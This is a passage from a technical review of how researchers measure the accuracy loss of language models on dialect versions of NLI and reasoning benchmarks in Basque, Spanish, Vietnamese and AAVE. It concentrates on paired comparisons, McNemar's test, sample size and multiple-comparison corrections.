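Accuracy falls by 11.65 points from the translated standard test (83.42) to the dialect test (71.77), but two thirds of that drop, 7.79 points, is between the translated test and the native standard pairs, which are both in standard Basque. The dialect version accounts for the remaining 3.86 points, or about 24 of the 621 items, a loss small enough to need a significance test. Someone who had only the translated and dialect tests would report a dialect gap about three times as large.

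Several differences between the translated and native sets could explain the 7.79 points. The translated items began as English sentences from many genres, while the native premises come from recent Basque news. The writers of the native hypotheses were also told to avoid giveaway words such as negations. XLM-RoBERTa was trained for the task on translated English, which resembles XNLIeu much more than it resembles Basque news, and Bengoetxea and colleagues attribute the drop to this mismatch between training and test data. Their experiment cannot show how much each cause contributed, but measuring the effect of dialect does not require this, because the paired comparison excludes them all.

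An unpaired comparison can also make the gap look too small. Gemma 2 27B, a generative model from 2024, did slightly better on the native items than on the translated ones. Bengoetxea and colleagues had not fine-tuned it on translated MultiNLI, so the translated items were less likely to be familiar to it. Its figures below come from a few-shot prompt that presents each item as a question with three answer choices.

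| Model | Translated standard items | Native standard items | Same native items in dialect | Unpaired gap | Paired gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 83.42% | 75.63% | 71.77% | 11.65 | 3.86 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 65.27% | 68.28% | 60.39% | 4.88 | 7.89 |

In the unpaired figures, XLM-RoBERTa appears to lose more than twice as much accuracy as Gemma, but in the paired figures, Gemma loses about twice as much as XLM-RoBERTa. XLM-RoBERTa is still the more accurate model on dialect items, but without the native standard items, a reader would have wrongly concluded that the change of dialect reduces its accuracy more than Gemma's.

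XLM-RoBERTa scores 73.21% on the full dialect set, which would reduce the gap to 2.42 points. The result differs because the full set's 894 pairs include repeats. These are the *hika* versions and the ten sentences that four speakers each adapted, whose questions count four times.

The published accuracies imply that XLM-RoBERTa answered about 76% of the 273 extra pairs correctly, compared with 71.77% of the other 621. Gemma's score also rises with the extra pairs included, from 60.39% to 61.52%. The sentences with several versions probably happen to be easy. The standard set contains each of them only once, so comparing XLM-RoBERTa's 75.63% on that set with its 73.21% on all 894 dialect pairs gives the easy sentences more weight in the dialect score. Bengoetxea and colleagues removed the repeats before testing for significance. A researcher who wanted to keep all 894 pairs could instead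 count each standard item as many times as it has dialect versions.

### Words shared by premise and hypothesis

Rewriting can also reduce the word overlap between premise and hypothesis, a cue that has little to do with meaning. A hypothesis that repeats most of its premise often follows from it, so a model can gain some accuracy on NLI from shared words alone. Suppose a premise and its hypothesis both contain *itzali*, the standard Basque verb for switching off. If a speaker changes the verb in the premise to the Western *amatatu* and the hypothesis stays in standard Basque, the two sentences lose a shared word. A model that relied on the overlap would then do worse even if it had learned both verbs.

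To check for this, Bengoetxea and colleagues measured the edit distance between premise and hypothesis in the standard and dialect versions. The average distance was about the same in both, but accuracy was lower in dialect, and the same held for Spanish. They conclude that overlap explains little of the loss in accuracy and that the dialect itself is probably responsible.

The check makes the shortcut a less likely explanation, but it is imprecise. A premise and its hypothesis usually differ by dozens of characters. Replacing *itzali* with *amatatu* can change that difference by only a few characters, yet it may remove the only content word the sentences share. An average over hundreds of pairs could easily hide such losses. Counting the whole words or tokens that the two sentences share would be a more precise test.

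### Lost meaning and the size of the gap

Every dialect version is also a rewording, and a model might do worse on any rewording of a question, even one in the standard variety. The best control would be a paraphrase in the standard language by the same writer. The Vietnamese data contain something close to this, because the northern rewrites went through the same process as the others but stay near the standard. The ten models that Tran and colleagues tested scored on average 0.42 points higher on the northern rewrites than on the originals. On the rewrites for the region around Hue, which were the least predictable, they averaged 6.17 points lower than on the originals. Rewording alone therefore seems to do little to lower scores, at least in Vietnamese.

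A rewrite that changes the meaning is a more serious problem. Oh and colleagues found an example in earlier work that used a language model to apply grammar rules. One rule replaces the simple past with the present perfect. Its worked example turned "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum", which leaves out "yesterday". The model copied the omission, so "It rained on Monday" became "It has rained." Suppose the hypothesis is "Monday was wet." The original premise entails it but the rewritten one does not, so the correct label changes to neutral, and a model that reads the new premise correctly will be marked wrong against the original label.

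Sometimes the target variety has no way to keep a distinction that the question depends on. *Global PIQA* had to drop a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of its varieties use the same verb for both. In all, it dropped six of 109 questions from every variety, some because the English was ambiguous and some because of the translations. Removing a faulty question from every variety loses a little data but keeps the versions parallel.

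VialectBench has enough information to estimate how much damage lost meaning could do. Suppose that all the rewrites its reviewers flagged for lost meaning, 6.5% of the total, stayed in the set. The ten models average about 62% on the standard items, so imagine a model with that accuracy that understands every dialect perfectly:

1. On the 93.5% of rewrites that kept their meaning, it does exactly as well as on the originals.
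2. On the originals of the remaining 6.5%, it is right 62% of the time, as elsewhere.
3. In the worst case, every change of meaning makes the recorded answer wrong, and the model loses all the points it had earned on those items.

The loss is 0.065 × 0.62 = 0.040, or about 4 percentage points. A model that has no difficulty reading dialect could therefore show a dialect gap of 4 points. Tran and colleagues report an average gap of 2.82 points, so faulty rewrites could in principle account for all of it.

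The true effect is probably much smaller. Many changes in meaning don't change the correct answer, and a model will sometimes match an outdated answer by chance. If accuracy on the faulty items fell to one in three instead of zero, the loss would be 0.065 × (0.62 − 0.33), or 1.9 points.

GPT-4o's results support the same conclusion. If a rewrite changes the right answer but the answer key stays the same, a model that reads the rewrite correctly is marked wrong, and a strong model has the most correct answers to lose. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was the strongest of the ten, with an average of 77.8% on the standard items, yet its score fell by only about one point on the dialect versions. Unless it often guessed what the writers had meant to say, faulty rewrites can't have lowered its score by much more than that.

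The bound leaves out the 21.4% of rewrites that reviewers said kept their meaning only partly, and some of those may have wrong answers too. It also applies only if the flagged rewrites stayed in the set. If the team repaired or replaced them, this source of error largely disappears.

### What else the rewriting brings in

Work on English gives some idea of how much it matters when one translator's habits represent a whole dialect. For five national varieties, Oh and colleagues asked three speakers or linguists to rate lists of dialect features. In 82.1% of cases, all three agreed on whether a feature was present. For the other 18%, a test written by only one of the three would depend on which one the researchers had hired. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences within a country, since one comment described a feature as common in Dublin. Adding more items by the same translator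 does not help, because they only measure more precisely how a model handles that translator's dialect.

Most dialect versions change vocabulary, grammar and spelling together, so the score gap reflects their combined effect. A model could misread *Mikelek ordenagaillua amatatu dau* because of the spelling, the verb or the auxiliary.

The Spanish half of XNLIvar suggests that spelling has its own effect on accuracy. Bengoetxea and colleagues found higher accuracy for Ecuador and Uruguay, whose speakers mostly replaced words, than for the three places whose speakers mostly respelled them, even though the respelled sentences were closer to the standard in edit distance. But the speakers mostly worked on different sentences, so the comparison between dialects is unpaired.

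Researchers can separate these effects by making several versions of each item. Oh and colleagues made one English set that changes only vocabulary and spelling, and other sets that also change grammar. The difference between a model's scores on the first set and on the others is then mostly due to grammar.

Register, the level of formality, is harder to separate from region. The XNLIvar guidelines called for informal wording as well as dialect features, so the 3.86-point gap may include some difficulty with casual language. English dialect tests have the same problem. The atlas behind Multi-VALUE lists the filler word *like*, as in "He was, like, very angry", as a dialect feature, but Oh and colleagues note that speakers of Standard American English also use it constantly. A dialect version full of *like* therefore partly measures how well a model handles informal speech. A third version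 of each item, informal but otherwise standard, would show how much of the gap comes from informality.

Rewriting only part of an item, as in the Vietnamese NLI items and passage questions, leaves the item in a mix of two varieties. The average loss was 1.45 points for NLI and 5.21 points for passage questions, the largest loss among the four tasks. Tran and colleagues suggest that a dialect question is harder to match to the right part of a standard passage. If so, some of the loss comes from mixing the two varieties. A passage in the same dialect might be easier to match, but it might also be harder because the model would have more dialect to read.

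A fuller design would test all four combinations of standard and dialect premises and hypotheses. VialectBench includes only two of them, the fully standard version and a standard premise with a dialect hypothesis. XNLIvar probably pairs a dialect premise with a standard hypothesis, so the two NLI gaps may not measure quite the same thing.

Keeping the content identical also means keeping the culture of the source. In a conversation from Oh and colleagues about meals on a cross-country road trip, the Australian version mentions *car parks* and *service stations* but still recommends Yelp, an American review service. The researchers acknowledge that American assumptions remain throughout their parallel text. They also told the model that rewrote the conversations to convert measurements into local units, so the content is not completely identical. A parallel test measures how well a model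 handles dialect wording on subjects that someone else chose. Questions written by dialect speakers, like the separate sets in Global PIQA, are better for finding out whether a model knows about their lives.

### Questions that models have seen before

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the answer to the standard version of a question will get it right whether or not it can make the inference, but that may not help when the question is reworded in a dialect. The standard score then overstates the model's ability, and the gap between the two scores reflects memorised answers that the model failed to recall as well as any difficulty with the dialect.

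COPA is especially exposed to memorisation because its English questions have been public since 2011. The DIALECT-COPA team withholds its dialect test items, so models are less likely to have memorised the dialect answers. Such memorisation would make the gap between standard and dialect scores look too small. Models may still have memorised the English originals or any public standard versions, which could make the gap look too large. Tran and colleagues took their standard items from four existing Vietnamese test sets, the earliest from 2020, so models may have memorised those items too.

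Memorised test items cannot explain XLM-RoBERTa's 3.86-point gap. The model is several years older than the native Basque pairs, which Heredia and colleagues published in 2024, and its fine-tuning data came from MultiNLI. To rule out memorisation in newer models, researchers could write new standard items and their dialect versions and keep both private until they finish testing.

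## How to measure the gap and test whether it is real

XLM-RoBERTa's gap of 3.86 points on the native Basque pairs can look small or large depending on how a researcher expresses it. It could also be due to chance, because the 621 items are only a sample of the possible questions. Pairing the items shows which individual answers changed, but this helps a researcher judge whether the gap is due to chance only if they use a significance test for paired answers.

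### Four ways to express one loss

S is accuracy on the standard version, D is accuracy on the dialect version, and C is the accuracy of blind guessing. The table shows four measures for two of the Basque results from the previous section.

| Measure | Formula | XLM-RoBERTa large (75.63% to 71.77%) | Gemma 2 27B (68.28% to 60.39%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect gap | S − D | 3.9 points | 7.9 points |
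| Relative drop | (S − D) / S | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| Increase in errors | (S − D) / (1 − S) | 15.8% | 24.9% |
| Share of skill lost | (S − D) / (S − C) | 9.1% | 22.6% |

The last row uses skill above chance, a rescaled accuracy equal to (accuracy − C) / (1 − C), where C is chance accuracy. It is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that gets everything right. With three labels, C is 1/3, so XLM-RoBERTa's skill falls from 0.63 to 0.58.

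Gemma does worse on all four measures here, but the measures can disagree. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, introduced ReDial, a set of 1,216 problems in coding, mathematics, logic and planning. Speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), the dialect that English parallel tests study most, rewrote each problem. Of two 2024 models, GPT-o1 fell from 89.2% on the original problems to 86.6% on the AAVE versions, and Mistral-7B fell from 29.7% to 21.4%. Mistral has the larger gap, 8.3 points against 2.6, but its errors rose by only 12%, compared with 24% for GPT-o1, because it was already getting most of the problems wrong.

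The relative drop is the least useful of the four measures when random guessing scores high. On COPA, where guessing scores 50%, a model that falls from 60% to 50% has lost its entire advantage over chance. Its relative drop is only 17%, while its share of skill lost is 100%.

That measure becomes unstable when a model starts close to chance. On the NLI items that Tran and colleagues had rewritten for the region around Hue, GPT-4o fell from 74% to 69% and Llama 3.1 8B from 48% to 45%. GPT-4o has the larger gap in points, but Llama lost 20% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. The test has only 100 items, so one more correct dialect answer would have cut Llama's loss to 14%. The safest default is to report the gap in points next to the score on the standard version. Readers can calculate the other measures from those two numbers.

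### Answers that flip in both directions

Each item in a parallel test has one of four outcomes:

| | Dialect version right | Dialect version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard version right** | a | b (harmful flips) |
| **Standard version wrong** | c (helpful flips) | d |

With n items, the dialect gap is (b − c) / n, where b is the number of harmful flips (right in the standard version, wrong in the dialect) and c is the number of helpful flips (the reverse). The two accuracies give the difference between b and c, but not the value of either. GPT-4o recognised the emotion in 60 of 100 Vietnamese items in the standard version and in 60 of 100 in the Hue version. It may have got the same 60 right both times, or it may have lost 40 of them and gained the other 40, which would change 80 of the 100 results and still leave a gap of zero.

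Tran and colleagues report a harmful-flip rate of 6.54% for the four central dialect groups, averaged over their ten models, and the average gap for those groups is about 3.9 points. If the rate is a share of all items, roughly 2.7% of items must have flipped the helpful way, or about two helpful flips for every five harmful ones. This is only an estimate, because for passage questions the flip rate counts exact matches, while the gap gives partial credit for overlapping words.

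When a model is nearly undecided between two labels, any change of wording can change its answer in either direction. A helpful flip may happen for this reason, not because the model finds the dialect easier, and some harmful flips must happen the same way. Counting only the harmful flips therefore exaggerates the effect of dialect.

Tran and colleagues also looked for damage that does not show up as a flip. For items that a model answered correctly in both versions, they compared the probabilities it gave the correct answer in each. A drop means the model came closer to an error. They left GPT-4o out of this comparison because they could not get comparable probabilities for it.

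### A gap of zero without any ability

Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 33.0% on every version of the Vietnamese NLI items. Its skill above chance is (0.330 − 0.333) / 0.667, which is practically zero, so it had no skill for a change of dialect to reduce. Ranking the ten models by the gap alone would still make it the most robust.

On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 68% in standard Vietnamese but 57% in two of the central dialects, which shows that it reads dialect less well. The gap appeared once the model did well enough on the standard version for its accuracy to fall.

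A low score can hide a gap even when the model is not guessing on every item. Suppose a model can work out 10% of the NLI items and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 40%. If dialect wording leaves it guessing on half of the items it could work out, accuracy falls only to about 37%. A strong model that had to guess on half of the items it could otherwise work out would drop by more than 30 points. Tran and colleagues make a similar point about Vistral-7B, a model adapted to Vietnamese, which has a small average gap of 1.5 points and low scores throughout.

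### Scores below chance

Vistral-7B scored 19% on the standard NLI items and between 17% and 21% on the dialect versions, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing. One likely cause is the format of its answers. Tran and colleagues required every response in JSON, a structured format that software can read, and then extracted the label. A response with no recognisable label cannot earn a point, so formatting failures can push a model's score below chance.

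Formatting errors may not be the whole explanation. Vistral scored 88% on the multiple-choice questions, which also required JSON, and the NLI items come from a collection whose writers aimed to produce items that models would get wrong. A model that repeatedly makes the kind of error these items were designed to cause can also score below chance. The paper doesn't report the number of unusable responses, which would separate the two causes.

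The Basque results contain a more extreme case. Bengoetxea and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, whether two sentences were "entailed, contradicted or undetermined" and told it to reply with one of three labels. It scored 7.05% on the native standard pairs and 14.33% on the dialect set, which at face value means it was twice as accurate on dialect. When the prompt also contained the solved English examples, the scores rose to 36.24% and 37.04%, probably because the examples showed the model how to answer. Adding examples doesn't always help this much, though. With a differently worded prompt that included them, the model scored only 17.90% on the standard pairs.

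Researchers can reduce the effect of answer format by accepting any answer whose meaning is clear. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested newer models on a revised ReDial that required planning answers in seconds. A reply such as "3 days 7 hours" breaks that rule even when the duration is correct, and Yang notes that a looser matching procedure could still analyse such replies. The procedure has to treat both versions alike, and researchers should report the share of unusable replies for each. If dialect questions produce more unusable replies, the model serves dialect users less well, but its inference has not necessarily failed.

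### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the items a model gets right only in the standard version outnumber those it gets right only in the dialect version by more than chance would explain. It excludes items the model got right in both versions or wrong in both, because they don't show which version is harder. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the test on a closely related problem, comparing one model's answers to the same prompts in Chinese and English.

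The reasoning has four steps:

1. Assume that neither version is harder. Each flip is then equally likely to be harmful or helpful, like the toss of a fair coin.
2. With b + c flips, the difference b − c will be zero on average, with a standard deviation of √(b + c).
3. Divide the observed difference by that standard deviation and square the result. This gives the statistic (b − c)² / (b + c).
4. Compare it with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. A value above 3.84 has a probability, or p-value, below .05 if the assumption in step 1 is true.

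On the 621 Basque pairs, XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy falls from 75.63% to 71.77%, or from about 470 correct answers to 446, a net loss of 24. Bengoetxea and colleagues do not report how many individual answers flipped between correct and incorrect, and the test result depends on that number. Both columns below fit the published accuracies.

| | Few flips | Many flips |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 428 | 378 |
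| Harmful flips (b) | 42 | 92 |
| Helpful flips (c) | 18 | 68 |
| Wrong in both versions | 133 | 83 |
| McNemar's statistic | 24² / 60 = 9.6 | 24² / 160 = 3.6 |
| p-value | about .002 | about .06 |

The gap is the same in both columns. A surplus of 24 harmful flips is convincing among 60 flips but much less so among 160, because chance produces a surplus that large more often when there are more flips. The gap stops being statistically significant at about 150 flips, or about a quarter of the items. If the flip rate were similar to the roughly 9% in the central Vietnamese dialects, about 57 Basque answers would have flipped and the gap would be clearly significant. This comparison is only a rough guide, since the models and the rewriting differ.

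Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions gives a p-value of about .12. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of Yiddish language models, prefers McNemar's test because it controls for each item's difficulty, which makes real differences easier to detect.

The chi-square distribution is a poor approximation when few answers flip. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common rule and computes the coin-toss probability exactly when there are fewer than 25 flips. Suppose a model loses six points on 100 items. With six harmful flips and no helpful ones, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or .03. With eight harmful flips and two helpful ones, it is .11.

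### The significance claims for Basque and Spanish

The second version of *Lost in Variation* reports that the difference between 75.63% and 71.77% is "highly statistically significant" (p < .001) according to a chi-square test of independence. McNemar's test would give a p-value that small only if no more than 52 of the 621 answers had switched between correct and incorrect. That is possible, but the Spanish results suggest that the reported test measured something other than this difference.

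After the researchers removed repeats, Llama 3.1 70B answered 480 of the standard Spanish pairs correctly (77.29%) and 479 of their dialect versions (77.13%). The paper calls the differences for generative models highly significant in both languages (p < .001), but no sound test of whether dialect lowered this score could have found a highly significant difference. With a net loss of one item, McNemar's statistic is 1 / (b + c), where b + c is the number of items the model got right in only one version. The statistic therefore cannot exceed 1, and p cannot be less than about .32. A test that treats the scores as separate samples gives a p of about .95.

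Applied to paired answers, a test of independence checks whether getting an item right in the standard version is related to getting it right in dialect. The two are almost always related, because some questions are easier than others in any wording.

If the results on the two versions were unrelated, XLM-RoBERTa would get about 338 items right in both (470 × 446 / 621) in each column of the table above. It gets 428 right in both in the first column, where the test of independence gives a statistic of about 354, and 378 in the second, where the statistic is about 71. Both values put p far below .001, although McNemar's test gives clear evidence of a dialect effect in the first column and borderline evidence in the second. A model with no dialect gap would normally produce a significant result on the test of independence too.

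This diagnosis is an inference from the published figures. Bengoetxea and colleagues do not print the tables behind their tests, and a different error might have produced the same claims. Their models' answers to the individual items would show whether the diagnosis is right.

Gemma 2 27B's scores are enough to show that its Basque loss is statistically significant, even without the reported p-value. It answered 424 items correctly in the standard version and 375 in dialect, a net loss of 49. Because it got 197 standard items wrong, it had at most 197 helpful flips (wrong in standard, right in dialect) and therefore at most 246 harmful ones. With that many flips, McNemar's statistic is 49² / 443, or 5.4, and p is about .02. XLM-RoBERTa's scores alone don't establish that its smaller loss is significant, because p could be as high as about .18. The Spanish result for Llama provides no evidence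 of a dialect gap.

These calculations treat the 621 items as independent, but the set has 207 premises, each with three hypotheses. If a model misreads a dialect premise, all three answers may change together. If results for hypotheses with the same premise had a correlation of 0.2, a standard adjustment would divide the statistic by 1 + 2 × 0.2, or 1.4. XLM-RoBERTa's 9.6 would fall to 6.9, which is still significant, and its 3.6 would fall to 2.6. Gemma's worst case of 5.4 would fall to 3.9, just above the threshold.

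### How many items are enough

In a test with 100 items, each answer is worth one percentage point. The Vietnamese accuracies for NLI, emotion recognition and multiple choice are all whole percentages, which fits 100 items per task. GPT-4o's five-point loss on the Hue version of the NLI items would then be a net loss of five answers. Even if five answers changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right, the exact test would give a p-value of .06, so a five-point gap on 100 items can't reach the usual .05 threshold.

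To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the .05 level, a researcher needs roughly 7.85 × (share of answers that flip) / (gap)² items. The table uses this formula to give the smallest gap that a test of each size can reliably detect.

| Test | Items | If 10% of answers flip | If 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| VialectBench, one task in one dialect | 100 | 9 points | 13 points |
| DIALECT-COPA, withheld test items | 500 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
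| XNLIvar without repeats | 621 | 3.6 points | 5.0 points |
| ReDial | 1,216 | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Parallel XNLIvar, one dialect | about 5,000 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |

These figures are optimistic for the NLI sets, because those sets have several hypotheses per premise. Even so, the expansion by Bengoetxea and colleagues to about 5,000 items per dialect lets a Basque test detect much smaller gaps. The larger set would probably reveal a two-point loss on Western Basque that the original 621 pairs would probably miss.

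Averaging over many models is a poor substitute for testing more items. Nine of the ten models in the Vietnamese study did worst on the Hue rewrites, but all ten answered the same 400 rewrites, so a few faulty ones could lower every model's score. Adding models makes the result more certain for those rewrites but does much less to show that it would hold for new ones.

### Many comparisons at once

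Ten models, six dialects and four tasks give 240 comparisons with the standard version. If dialect made no difference, up to about 12 of them would fall below p = .05 by chance. Tran and colleagues report no significance tests, so any single cell in their table is weak evidence of a real gap. The large average losses on passage questions in the central dialects are more trustworthy than a three-point gap for one model on one task.

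The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 240 comparisons, a p-value must be below about .0002, so a small test would miss many real gaps. Lin and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which is a little less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold. For the 25 combinations of model and prompt in their main results, the smallest would have to be below .05/25, the next below .05/24, and so on until one fails. With McNemar's test and this correction, they found a significant loss in AAVE for every model except Llama 3 8B. In 2026, Yang used the same methods for newer models, including GPT-5.5.

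Another option is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) applies to McNemar's tests between pairs of models. It limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. This suits a broad survey of dialects, where one false alarm does little harm. A claim that a particular model fails speakers of a particular dialect needs the stricter correction or a single comparison chosen in advance.

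### Prompts, runs and intervals

A p-value from McNemar's test covers the luck of which questions are in the test. It does not cover the choice of prompt, which can change the gap by several points. Bengoetxea and colleagues tried five prompts on each generative model. The last of them calls the model an expert linguist and explains the task. They label it "chain of thought", the usual name for prompts that make a model reason in steps, although it asks for a one-word answer. These are the Basque gaps in points:

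| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a label, no examples | 0.9 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Request for a label, with examples | 4.9 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Question, no examples | −7.3 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Question, with examples | −0.8 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Expert linguist, with examples | −4.4 | 11.5 | 8.9 |

The dialect scores used to compute these gaps include the repeated sentences, so the comparison is not perfectly paired. The two larger models are still less accurate on the dialect versions with every prompt, which is better evidence of a real gap than any one row. For the 8B model, the direction of the gap depends on the prompt.

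The gaps also need to be read alongside the scores on the standard pairs. Llama 3.1 70B had its smallest gap, 5.0 points, with the prompt that gave it only 38.81% on those pairs, so it lost 92% of its margin above chance. With the expert prompt, the gap was more than twice as large, but the model started from 60.71% and lost 42% of its margin.

GPT-4o's results on ReDial depend even more on the prompt. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, its accuracy was 11.6 points lower in AAVE when it received the problem alone and 4.3 points lower when the prompt also told it to think step by step. Most of the larger drop came from the 240 planning problems, where accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. That accounts for about 113 of the roughly 141 correct answers it lost overall. The speakers had also rewritten the instruction about how to mark the final answer, so part of the drop in planning may be due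 to formatting errors.

Generative models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Output is most repeatable at a temperature of zero, which Lin and colleagues and Tran and colleagues both used. Lin and colleagues then tested five models at higher temperatures, with three answers per question. GPT-4o's gap generally narrowed but did not close, and the other models changed less. Yang's statistics rely on variation between paired items, because repeating every experiment with different random seeds would have taken too much computing.

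Fine-tuning the same encoder model twice gives slightly different results. XLM-RoBERTa's Basque scores do not correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 621, but they fit averages over three runs, with totals of 1,409 and 1,337 correct answers out of 1,863. If the scores are such averages, the flip counts in the worked example describe a typical run. Treating the 1,863 answers as separate items would be a mistake, because each question appears three times.

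An interval tells a reader more than a p-value, because it also gives the plausible size of the gap. The paired bootstrap produces one by imitating the choice of new questions:

1. Draw 207 premises at random from the 207 in the set, allowing the same premise to come up more than once.
2. For each premise drawn, take all three hypotheses with the model's answers to both versions.
3. Calculate the dialect gap for this new set.
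4. Repeat the procedure several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Drawing whole premises keeps related hypotheses together, so the interval accounts for the possibility that their answers may flip together. Keeping both versions of each item preserves the pairing. If a study has several runs or prompts, the researcher can average each item's results over them before step 1. The interval then describes the average gap for those runs or prompts.

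A simpler calculation that treats the items as independent shows roughly how wide the interval is for XLM-RoBERTa. With 42 harmful and 18 helpful flips, the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.3 points. With 92 and 68, it runs from just below zero to 7.8 points. Even the narrower interval includes both a gap that few users would notice and one more than four times as large.

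## Natural language inference in Basque, Spanish and Vietnamese dialects

Nearly every model tested on NLI is less accurate in dialect than in the standard variety, but the size of the loss varies widely. In Basque, the two multilingual encoders lose about two to four points, and the large generative models usually lose six to eleven. The same models mostly lose less than three points in Spanish. In Vietnamese, where only the hypothesis is in dialect, the average loss is 1.45 points. The models date from 2018 to 2025, and there seem to be no published results for 2026 models on any of these tests.

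### Early scores from machine-translated tests

In 2024, DIALECTBENCH reported the first NLI scores for a wide range of dialects. Faisal and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders, XLM-RoBERTa and multilingual BERT, on English NLI data and tested them on machine translations of the XNLI test set. Multilingual BERT is the older of the two and was trained on Wikipedia in about a hundred languages. The table shows some of the larger and smaller gaps.

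| Standard variety | Other variety | XLM-RoBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa's gap | Multilingual BERT's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | Najdi (central Arabia) | 73.83% → 69.02% | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Standard Arabic | Egyptian | 73.83% → 65.87% | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Standard Arabic | Tunisian | 73.83% → 50.18% | 23.7 | 18.0 |
| Norwegian Bokmål | Norwegian Nynorsk | 79.44% → 71.16% | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Latvian | East Latvian | 73.57% → 54.19% | 19.4 | 11.5 |
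| Italian | Sicilian | 78.08% → 56.17% | 21.9 | 11.0 |

Faisal and colleagues report the relative drop in score instead of the gap in points. By that measure, XLM-RoBERTa scores 32% lower on Tunisian Arabic than on standard Arabic.

Several of these gaps are far larger than any that human-written Basque or Spanish versions have produced since. Poor translation by NLLB-200 may explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it. Multilingual BERT answered 62.69% of the Sicilian items correctly, so the Sicilian text kept enough meaning to allow at least that score. XLM-RoBERTa, the better encoder in most languages, scored only 56.17% on the same text. At least 6.5 points of its Sicilian loss must therefore come from the encoder itself.

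The Kurdish results show that a weak model can hide a gap between dialects. XLM-RoBERTa scored 63.45% on Northern Kurdish and 44.93% on Central Kurdish. Multilingual BERT scored about 40% on both, not far above guessing, and did slightly better on Central Kurdish.

### Three ways to use an encoder

XNLIvar made it possible to measure the loss on text by human speakers. In their 2025 experiments, Bengoetxea and colleagues tested XLM-RoBERTa large and mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder from 2021, in three set-ups:

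1. In model transfer, the encoder learns the task from the original English MultiNLI pairs and then answers questions in Basque or Spanish.
2. In translate-train, a machine first translates the training pairs into standard Basque or Spanish. The encoder trains on the translations and then answers questions in the same language.
3. In translate-test, the encoder trains on English, and a machine translates the test questions into English. The encoder never reads any Basque or Spanish.

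(Faisal and colleagues also use the name "translate-test", but for their translated test set. Their encoders did model transfer.)

The table compares accuracy on the 621 native standard pairs with accuracy on the full dialect sets. The Spanish standard pairs are translations of the Basque ones.

| Set-up | Encoder | Basque | Gap | Spanish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model transfer | XLM-RoBERTa | 72.09% → 68.24% | 3.85 | 74.02% → 73.07% | 0.95 |
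| Model transfer | mDeBERTa | 70.21% → 67.26% | 2.95 | 74.13% → 71.57% | 2.56 |
| Translate-train | XLM-RoBERTa | 75.63% → 73.21% | 2.42 | 74.61% → 73.72% | 0.89 |
| Translate-train | mDeBERTa | 72.14% → 69.77% | 2.37 | 72.25% → 70.77% | 1.48 |
| Translate-test | XLM-RoBERTa | 75.85% → 71.63% | 4.22 | 73.86% → 71.77% | 2.09 |
| Translate-test | mDeBERTa | 72.68% → 70.28% | 2.40 | 72.30% → 69.89% | 2.41 |

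All twelve comparisons show a loss, though some losses are small enough to be due to chance. The full dialect sets contain easy repeated sentences, which probably make most of the gaps look slightly smaller than they are. Without these sentences, XLM-RoBERTa's translate-train gap grows from 2.42 to 3.86 points in Basque and from 0.89 to 1.61 in Spanish.

Bengoetxea and colleagues conclude that dialect lowers performance much more in Basque than in Spanish, where they describe the loss as less than one point in most cases. In their results, only XLM-RoBERTa loses less than one point in Spanish, and only in two of the three set-ups. mDeBERTa loses nearly as much in Spanish as in Basque, with average losses of 2.2 and 2.6 points. The difference between the languages is much clearer in the generative models.

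In model transfer, Spanish accuracy was higher than Basque accuracy, since the encoder had to apply what it learned in English to Basque, a very different language. But contrary to their description of Spanish accuracy as consistently higher, XLM-RoBERTa trained on translated Basque did slightly better on the standard Basque pairs (75.63%) than on their Spanish translations (74.61%).

Training on data translated into Basque (translate-train) improved accuracy on dialect as well as standard pairs, even though the translations were in the standard variety. Compared with model transfer, it raised XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy by 3.5 points on the standard pairs and 5.0 on the dialect pairs, and mDeBERTa's by 1.9 and 2.5. Heredia and colleagues had already found that translate-train worked best overall for standard Basque, with a smaller advantage on native pairs than on translated ones. In Spanish,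 translate-train added less than a point to XLM-RoBERTa's scores and lowered mDeBERTa's.

A translate-test score depends on the translator as well as the encoder. Take the premise *Mikelek ordenagailua amatatu dau* ("Mikel has switched off the computer") and the hypothesis "The computer is on." If the translator mistranslates the dialect word *amatatu* as "bought", the English premise no longer contradicts the hypothesis, and the encoder can give the wrong answer even if it processes the English correctly. A translator that handled dialect as well as the standard language would close most of the gap.

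XLM-RoBERTa's translate-test gap in Basque is 4.22 points, the largest in the table, which suggests that the translator had trouble with the dialects. But mDeBERTa lost only 2.40 points in the same set-up, so the size of the loss also depends on how well an encoder handles imperfect English. Bengoetxea and colleagues do not name the translation system. The public release of *XNLIvar* includes the English translations of both versions, so a bilingual reader could count how many sentences lost their meaning.

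### Encoders trained only on Basque

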